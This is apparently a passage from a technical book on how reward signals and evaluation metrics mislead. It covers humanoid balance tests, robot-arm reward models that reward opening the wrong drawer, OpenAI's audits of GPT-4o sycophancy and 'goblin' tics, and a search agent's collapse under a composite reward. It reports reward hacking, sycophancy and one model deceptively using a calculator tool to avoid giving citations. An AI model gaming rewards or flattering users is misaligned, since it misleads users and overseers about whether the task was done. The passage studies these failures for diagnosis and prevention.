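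Tilting the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m per degree, and a 20-degree tilt left it only 0.02 m off. Bora then fed the corrected motion straight to the joint controllers and let the policy add adjustments. Even without them, the motion held the foot off the ground.

*HuB* (2025) reports a close parallel on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. An earlier method, OmniH2O, abandoned the leg lift in a single-leg stand and failed all five trials, while the new policy succeeded in all five. Their average position errors were similar, at 32.1 mm and 29.6 mm, but OmniH2O had smaller errors in velocity and acceleration. The researchers had also discarded reference motions in which the centre of mass was more than 0.2 m from the centre of the supporting foot, which would probably have excluded Bora's original leg lift.

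Average position error also hid failures in the simulations. Removing a penalty for wrong foot contacts reduced the humanoid's success rate on a high kick from 100 per cent to 62 per cent, but the average error rose only from 67.2 mm to 67.7 mm.

Counting falls can be just as misleading. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight published humanoid policies on 90 simulated motions that require standing on one leg. No policy held a clean stance on any motion. SONIC fell least often, in 19 per cent of trials, but it stayed up in the rest by hopping or putting its raised foot down. The policies were general-purpose and not built for balance, so the result doesn't show that training had taught them a shortcut.

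Zhou and colleagues trained their own policy for the task, and it held a clean stance on 89 of the 90 motions. During training, the reward was almost uncorrelated with clean stances, and the best checkpoint was neither the last one nor the one with the highest reward. They also ran the policy on a real robot but did not report success rates for those trials.

### Foot lifts produced by noise

During training, a policy adds random noise to its actions to discover better ones. Bora's training log recorded foot height at 61 to 69 per cent of its target, but with the noise switched off, the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

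The noise on the ankle targets was about 40 degrees, compared with about 6 at the hips. It tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. The program counted this as height, even though the foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. More rollouts would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this error.

Bora now switches the noise off for evaluation and counts height only while the force on the foot is below 1 newton. The force condition would have caught this fault even with the noise on.

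### A weak push that seemed worse than a strong one

To test the robot's balance, Bora reset a group of simulated copies together, waited for a fixed time, and pushed them all at once. A sideways push that changed their velocity by 0.5 m/s made 88 per cent of them fall, but a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side made only 50 per cent fall.

The robots had all started together, so they were all at about the same point in their stride when they were pushed. Suppose a stride lasts 0.8 seconds and the push comes 2 seconds after the reset. Every robot is then halfway through its third stride, and the test measures how often a push at that point causes a fall. Using more robots makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how often they would fall if pushed at other points in the stride.

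Bora's remedy is to push each robot at a random time within a window at least as long as a stride. With a one-second window, falls increased with the strength of the push, and a large difference between left and right disappeared.

| Share of robots that fell | 0.5 m/s push | 1.0 m/s push | 1.5 m/s push | 2.0 m/s push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

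Bora used 32 robots and pooled the results from four push directions. The difference between 3 and 47 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 27 and 35 per cent could be, even if each figure combines 128 pushes.

Combining results across directions, or reporting only some directions, can also hide a failure. Another of Bora's test programs reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. The robots had no falls in that direction, but 38 per cent of them fell when pushed in another. A claim that the robot survives a push in every direction must be based on results from the worst direction.

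Synchronised resets can also distort training. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) studied training in which simulated robots all started their episodes together and the policy was updated every few steps. Each update then saw only one part of the task, such as the beginning, and the policy could forget what it had learned about the other parts. Starting the robots at different points in the episode improved learning speed and final performance. This supports Bora's concern about shared timing, though the study didn't test how shared timing affects measured fall rates.

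Experiments on a real robot also show that a stronger disturbance isn't always more dangerous. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, struck a Digit humanoid 36 times with a pneumatic ram while it stepped in place. With one controller, the robot recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s but fell at 3.216 m/s. With another, it fell at 3.89 m/s and recovered at 4.23 m/s. Weng and colleagues recorded the stage of the stride at each impact but didn't establish why the robot fell. They consider it unfair to test a robot at only one point in its stride.

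Van Marum and colleagues found a similar result when they used a falling weight to pull a standing Digit robot by a rope. The robot sometimes withstood a stronger sideways pull but fell under a weaker one. Stride timing is unlikely to explain this, because the robot wasn't walking. Chance may have played a part, since they made at most five attempts at each setting and stopped at the first fall. But they suspected that the 20-millisecond pushes simulated in training had been too brief. They trained a new policy with pushes of 200 to 500 milliseconds and longer-lasting commands, and it stayed upright in every test.

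## Can success and failure rise together when a model judges the video?

Bora could write a formula for the humanoid's waist angle because the simulator outputs it. Engineers working with a real robot often have only camera images to judge how well it followed an instruction such as "place the mug in the sink". They can ask a person to score every attempt or use a reward model that scores the video. Such a model usually has no written components to inspect.

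### How a model learns to score robot videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to score a robot's run from 1 (no progress on the instruction) to 5 (every requirement met). Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers made failures from them by cutting videos short or by pairing a video with a new instruction that the robot had carried out only partly or not at all. Their larger model, RoboReward-8B, had an average error of 0.67 points on about 2,800 human-checked examples, the lowest of the 22 models tested.

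In three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward-8B raised the success rate for moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5 to 50 per cent, while training with human scores raised it to 75 per cent. For opening a drawer, RoboReward-8B raised the rate from 10 to 80 per cent, and human scores raised it to 90. Each of these percentages comes from only 20 trials.

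Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, *Robometer*, on more than a million recordings, including many failures. For each frame, the model estimates how far the robot has progressed and the probability that it has succeeded. The model was also trained to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs showed a success and a failure at the same task, and some showed a normal video and one that ran partly backwards. Others included a video of a different task, for which the correct progress score was zero.

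Training with Robometer raised a real robot arm's success on a simple task from 20 to 85 per cent, while training with RoboReward reached 55 per cent. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its maximum score for an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores reinforced the wrong action and ended attempts early.

### High scores without any success

The usual warning about such models is that a policy may earn high scores without doing the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only rewards from a general-purpose vision-language model. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

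*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges. The policies found behaviour that looked successful to the judge but wasn't. The paper's own reward model, which writes out its reasoning about what changed between frames, taught robots 24 of 40 tasks from scratch, while each of the strong alternatives taught them fewer than 10.

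An engineer can catch this kind of failure by measuring true success on a few rollouts, because true success stays near zero. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which true success rises instead.

### Two tasks with labels from the simulator

In the drawer task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. In the stacking task, it must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or a slightly different red.

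Luo and colleagues sorted every rollout into one of three outcomes, using the positions and contacts recorded by the simulator:

- A success opens the middle drawer at least 54 mm, or leaves the red cube resting on the block.
- A wrong-object failure doesn't achieve this, but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, or stacks the decoy.
- Any other unsuccessful rollout is an "other failure". Most of these make little progress.

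The reward models had no access to these labels. Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and the reward for the whole rollout was its estimated probability of success at the last frame.

The researchers also trained control policies on true task completion. For the drawer, this reward was the distance the middle drawer had opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The controls started from the same policy and used the same algorithm and number of rollouts, so any difference in results must come from the reward or chance.

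### More successes and more wrong drawers

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without any reward-model training. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test rollouts and failed on the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
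| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Robometer training added slightly more wrong-object failures than successes. All five Robometer runs increased these failures by at least 9.2 points, while no run with the completion reward increased them by more than 4.1. The average difference between the two rewards was 9.2 ± 3.8 points. After three further runs with each reward, it was 8.3 ± 3.3, so the result doesn't depend only on the first set of runs.

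The two rewards differed much less in success. Completion training gained 3.7 points more, but the interval just includes zero, so someone comparing only success rates would have had little reason to distrust Robometer.

The wrong-object rate understates how often rollouts open the wrong drawer, because a rollout that opens both drawers counts as a success. The share of all rollouts that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points under Robometer and by 5.0 under completion.

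The effect was smaller with another starting policy and cabinet layout, where Robometer produced 5.3 ± 2.8 points more wrong-object failures than a completion reward. Luo and colleagues matched rollouts from before and after training to trace where the new outcomes came from. In five runs, 302 rollouts changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed from wrong-object failure to success. The policy had learned to do more with drawers in general, including the wrong ones.

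### Trials on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm with a matching cabinet. They ran 120 trials per condition, with the conditions in random order within each round.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies had 14.2 points more wrong-object failures than the completion policies, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The evidence for a rise in success is weaker, because the increase was 6.7 ± 9.2 points and could be zero. The trials do show that the extra wrong-object failures carry over from the simulator to a real arm that wasn't used for training.

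### Why an accurate reward model missed it

Before using a reward model, engineers usually check whether it gives successes higher scores than failures. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

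On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an overall AUROC of .850, but only .539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The interval for the second figure includes .5, which is chance level.

The overall figure can be high because it is a weighted average. Each comparison pairs a success with either a wrong-object failure or another failure. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then:

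overall AUROC = λ × (successes against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (successes against other failures)

The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ is 72 ÷ 424, or 0.17. The AUROC against the other failures was .914, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. Because most of the comparisons are easy, the overall AUROC can stay high when the model does badly on the few hard ones, just as an average return can stay high despite a rare fall.

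Something close to this happened with the other starting policy. Across 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes (an AUROC of .372), even though its overall AUROC was .813. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, so watching those 16 videos would have exposed the problem.

A stricter cut-off for success reduces some errors. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model that answered "yes" or "no" accepted too many failed attempts. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" greatly reduced these errors on 40 hand-labelled runs. This works when the model is less confident about failures than about successes. But in another set of drawer rollouts, a cut-off of 0.6 accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures and only 73 per cent of successes.

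### The right action on the wrong object

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer uses the name of the drawer by scoring the same videos with different instructions.

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Only upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction names the top drawer, it scores videos in which the middle drawer opened higher than those in which the top drawer opened. RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake, with average scores out of 5 of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top.

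Both models' training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but this evidently wasn't enough. Luo and colleagues recommend more examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene. Data made only by cutting successful videos short would not help, because it shows unfinished attempts on the right object.

A reward model should also give the same score when the wording changes but the task doesn't. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. One model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

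The same recording sometimes received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the final state, this happened 61 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 per cent with RoboReward-8B. The recordings came from RoboReward's own benchmark, which may favour the RoboReward models, although its tasks were not in the models' training data.

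RoboReward-8B's scores were therefore fairly steady when the wording changed, but they also barely moved when the instruction named a different drawer. Testing only with paraphrases would not reveal this fault.

### Which outcomes grow

Suppose training maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Write π₀(τ) for the initial probability of a rollout τ, π(τ) for its new probability, and r(τ) for its reward. The objective is:

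average of [ r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) ] over the new policy's rollouts

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, so optimisation is weak.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the objective. That requires r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to be the same for every rollout. Solving for π gives:

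π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential rule that Beigi and colleagues relied on to reconstruct a language model's reward. Adding up the rollouts with the same outcome gives that outcome's new share:

new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for the outcome) ÷ (average of exp(r/β) for all rollouts)

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so:

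new share ≈ old share × [1 + (outcome's average reward − overall average reward)/β]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, so a failure can become more common even if it scores lower than success. On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, against 0.32 overall. Both should become more common, while the other failures become less common.

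Suppose a policy starts with 20 per cent successes, 10 per cent wrong-object failures and 70 per cent other failures. Each success gets a reward of 0.7, and each failure of the other kinds gets 0.2. The table shows what happens if each wrong-object failure gets 0.6, just below a success, or 0.8, just above one.

| Reward for wrong object | β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
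| 0.6 | 0.2 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 21% | 79% | under 1% |

At β = 0.2, success and wrong-object failures both rise, whether the wrong object earns a reward of 0.6 or 0.8. With stronger optimisation, wrong-object failures become less common again if they earn 0.6, because the average reward eventually passes that value. If they earn 0.8, they come to dominate, and success falls back from 47 per cent to 21.

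Luo and colleagues saw such a takeover in a restricted form of drawer training. The policy's network stayed fixed, and training only chose among 24 random inputs to it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. They also show that under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers earn less on average, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards.

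The formula only approximates the main drawer experiments, because their algorithm limits the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the initial policy, and because training can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's rollouts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. The resulting predictions were more reliable about the direction of changes than their size. They put the increases at 9.7 points for success and 7.2 points for wrong-object failures, while eight Robometer runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a reward that combined Robometer with a trained success detector, the predicted gain in success was 27.7 points, but the actual gain was 15.5.

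### Predictions made before training

The stacking task was a harder test of the rule because Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions before training the policies. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the one now in the position it favored. A decoy stack therefore competed with a target stack, and the important comparison was between their scores.

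Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. In the table, the rewards are averages over the initial policy's rollouts, and the last column shows the share of wrong-object stacks before and after training on Robometer.

| Target's position | Decoy | Reward for target stacks | Reward for decoy stacks | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
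|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first placement, policies trained on true success completely stopped stacking the decoy, so the change under Robometer was 68.8 points worse than theirs (interval 61.0 to 76.9).

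In the second placement, training with Robometer raised success to 88 per cent because its bias toward the second position happened to favour the target. With the two cubes swapped, training with the same reward produced the opposite behaviour. An engineer who tested only the second placement would have wrongly concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

Decoy stacks scored above the average of all rollouts in every placement, because most rollouts stacked nothing and scored low. If the researchers had compared decoy stacks with that average, as in the drawer task, they would have wrongly predicted an increase in all three placements. They predicted the results correctly because they had first found out how the policy chooses a cube.

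### What the check requires

The rule gives an engineer a test to run before training. The engineer runs the initial policy, labels the outcome of each rollout, scores the rollouts with the reward model, and compares the average score of the feared failure with that of the competing outcomes. The test takes 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

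Those nine studies cover only two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and include physical trials only for the drawer. They are good evidence for the rule in these settings, but little evidence of how often wrong-object failures increase elsewhere. In the restricted form of training, these failures increased in 11 of 29 settings.

Someone must also name the failure in advance. The researchers knew to look for the wrong drawer, but if the policy had instead learned to slam the middle drawer, the rollout would have counted as a success. If the initial policy never produces a particular failure, there are no scores to average for it, although the policy might still learn it during training.

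A simulator can label outcomes automatically, but a real workplace usually can't. A person could label a few hundred videos of the initial policy, but engineers adopt a reward model to avoid labelling thousands more during training.

### Scoring a re-rendered video

Luo and colleagues also changed the reward so that it no longer gives credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, they restore the saved state for each of the eight frames, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and render the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If only the upper drawer was opened in a rollout, the new frames show no drawer being opened.

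On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule predicted no increase in them.

The training results matched the prediction. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same as with the completion reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

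On the physical arm, the new policies failed on the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, 13.3 ± 10.0 percentage points less than the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. These trials took place after the others, so a change in the laboratory could have contributed to the difference. *Mulligan* avoids this problem by alternating policies within a session.

In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back left 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 rollouts, so the reset produced the result rather than the re-rendering. A second control used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer rollouts had moved another drawer at least that far. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 rollouts.

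Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can restore a saved state. It also removes evidence of side effects. If a robot knocked over a vase while opening the middle drawer, the reset would stand the vase up again before Robometer scored the frames.

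## What have audits of reward signals found in language models?

Developers usually train chat models on several reward signals at once. OpenAI has published accounts of two problems that it linked to particular signals after the models were in use. Neither account gives the signals' weights, but both describe how the company looked for a cause. Researchers working with smaller models have published more of the numbers.

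### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

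During training, OpenAI rates responses on several things, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.05 to 1.00. Raising that weight to 1 puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.4 to 1.3, although the primary signal hasn't changed.

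OpenAI added the thumbs signal, the updated model was more sycophantic, and the company withdrew that model. OpenAI infers that the signal contributed to the sycophancy, but it calls this an "early assessment" and writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would test the link directly. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was more general and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

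Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. This shows that human feedback can reward agreement, so the thumbs signal may have done so in this update, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Why the tests before launch missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

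The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of positive feedback from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a problem that the measurements missed, but nobody had defined it as a failure that could be counted.

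### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation much closer to a component audit. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

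A rise of 175 per cent means the word became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the new rate could be a few mentions in a million responses or a few in a thousand. The company did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures became even more common. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

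This concentration didn't yet show that the reward was the cause. The Nerdy personality's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, included directions to use language playfully. The model might have mentioned goblins just because it was following those directions.

OpenAI therefore went back to outputs generated during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

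Comparing outputs for the same task keeps differences between tasks from explaining the result. Requests for fantasy stories, for example, might produce both more goblins and higher scores. But if answers with goblins were also more playful throughout, the playfulness rather than the word might have raised their scores. A stronger test, which OpenAI doesn't report, would replace only the creature words and score the answers again, much as *DynaCF* does with formatting.

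### What the 76.2 per cent leaves out

The figure shows how often the reward difference was positive, but not how large it was. The size matters a lot under the exponential rule that describes training with a KL penalty. If β is 0.05, an extra reward of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a goblin answer by about 2.7, while an extra 0.005 multiplies them by only about 1.1.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If the datasets were independent and positive and negative differences were equally likely, 16 or more of the 21 differences would be positive about 1.3 per cent of the time.

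That calculation applies to a single reward signal chosen in advance. OpenAI doesn't say how many signals it examined, and the more it examined, the more likely it was to find one that stood out by luck. But the signal it found belonged to the same personality that the ChatGPT data had already pointed to, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.02 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

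OpenAI thinks the habit transferred from the Nerdy condition to the others, and that training on the model's outputs can then reinforce it. Developers often use these outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the model learns to imitate those too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

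GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, but some other change in training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would help settle this. OpenAI later removed the reward, but it also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later drop in goblin mentions wouldn't show which change caused it.

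Occasional mentions of goblins do little harm, but OpenAI has found more serious habits. GPT-5.1 Thinking deceptively used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and OpenAI now tests for this behaviour. A forum commenter, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI as attributing the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

### A search agent that became less accurate

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. At first, he rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 steps, below that of Search-R1, a smaller published agent. The model often answered from memory when it should have searched.

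Verma then combined five reward components:

r = f + w₁g − w₂c − w₃d − w₄a

Here f measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grounding component, g, measures overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages. The other three components are penalties for the number of searches (c), repeated searches (d) and invalid tool calls (a).

Only f depends on whether the answer is right. If w₁ is 0.5 and each search subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a completely wrong answer based on one search, with a grounding score g of 0.9, earns 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. A partly correct answer based on three searches, with f = 0.3 and g = 0.5, earns 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.25, so training favours the wrong answer.

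In Verma's run, the reward was still rising at step 1,000, even though accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen. Around step 1,302, the model's answers grew long enough to hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so he attributed the collapses to the structure of the reward.

Verma's table shows only about one search per question at step 1,000, although he writes that the agent learned to search a lot in order to look thorough. The table fits the reward formula better than his description does, because each additional search reduces the reward. An agent could collect most of the grounding reward by searching once and reusing words from the result.

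### What the behavioural audit showed

When Verma labelled the wrong answers by type of failure, the main problem differed between sets of questions:

- On Natural Questions, the agent often found the right evidence but gave an imprecise answer.
- On PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, the search often missed the relevant facts.
- On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the agent didn't complete the chain of searches.

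Some failures were unrelated to the reward. Verma had limited the agent to too few turns, and raising the limit to four improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that needed several searches.

In one example record, the agent searched for the capital of Burkina Faso and correctly answered "Ouagadougou is the capital...", but it scored zero on exact match, the accuracy measure, presumably because it gave a sentence instead of just the name. A fall in exact match can therefore result from wordier answers as well as wrong ones.

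Verma discovered the collapse from the accuracy on held-out questions, not from the audit, and argues in hindsight that the audit would have caught it.

### Rewarding good habits only when the answer is right

Verma's solution was a correctness gate, which multiplies the other components by a number that depends on f:

r = f + f × σ(f) × (w₁g − w₂c − w₃d − w₄a)

The function σ(f) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The multiplier f × σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 when f is 0.3, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the example above, the partly correct answer now scores higher than the wrong one, with 0.3 + 0.17 × (0.25 − 0.3), or about 0.29, compared with 0.

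Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. He prefers a smooth gate to an on-off switch, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO and similar algorithms never differentiate the reward, so the smooth gate's practical advantage is probably that a nearly correct answer can still get some reward for good habits.

The gate also weakens the penalties, because a completely wrong answer earns zero whether it took one search or twenty. If the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37 points, a perfect answer earns less than a wrong one. Whether this can happen depends on the weights.

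Verma also notes that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays almost closed and the model can't learn from the other components. He suggests giving the model example answers first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

### Which parts of the search agent's story hold up

Verma removed parts of the reward and training method to see which mattered. Some of these tests were unfinished when he published the book in July 2026.

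| Change | How far the test got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only f | Stopped at about step 600 | Collapse and excessive searching |
| Remove the gate | Finished | Training survived, but results were worse |
| Remove Clip-Cov | Finished | Unstable results, worse on questions needing several searches |
| Use a constant gate | Finished | The worst of these first four, by Verma's ranking |
| Remove grounding | Ran out of memory at about step 618 | Suggests that grounding matters |
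| Remove the search cost | Paused at about step 250 | No conclusion |
| Remove the repetition penalty | Not started | None |

Clip-Cov, a method for keeping a policy's choices from becoming too uniform, may help explain a discrepancy in Verma's account. The original agent without a gate collapsed, while the one in this test survived, so something other than the gate must have differed between those runs.

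Verma also argues that the penalty for searching prevents excessive searches. But his evidence comes from the run that removed all four extra components, so it can't isolate the penalty's effect.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Two evaluations of the same later agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma does not resolve this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy he presents as the sign of reward hacking. His chapter on the collapse doesn't say how many questions he used to measure that fall. If he used about 36 from each of six datasets, as in his other early evaluations, the margin of error would be roughly 8 points, or less if both checkpoints answered the same questions.

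In Verma's comparison, his agent averages 28.2 per cent and Search-R1 averages 33.9. He attributes the agent's successes to the gated reward, but its scores on two datasets, 61.1 and 33.3 per cent, match those he reports elsewhere for a run in which he changed only the description of the search tool. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence of the gate's effect.

All of this comes from one author's account of his own training runs, and he acknowledges many of the gaps. Under the reward formula, wrong answers can earn credit for good habits. It is less certain how much this contributed to the collapse or how much the gate helped.

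### A preference for safe tools

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of reward components. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer questions by combining up to six calls to outside tools. A response could earn 1 point for valid format, up to 3 for following the tools' specifications (the parsing reward), 1 for running every call without an error, and 5 for a correct answer.

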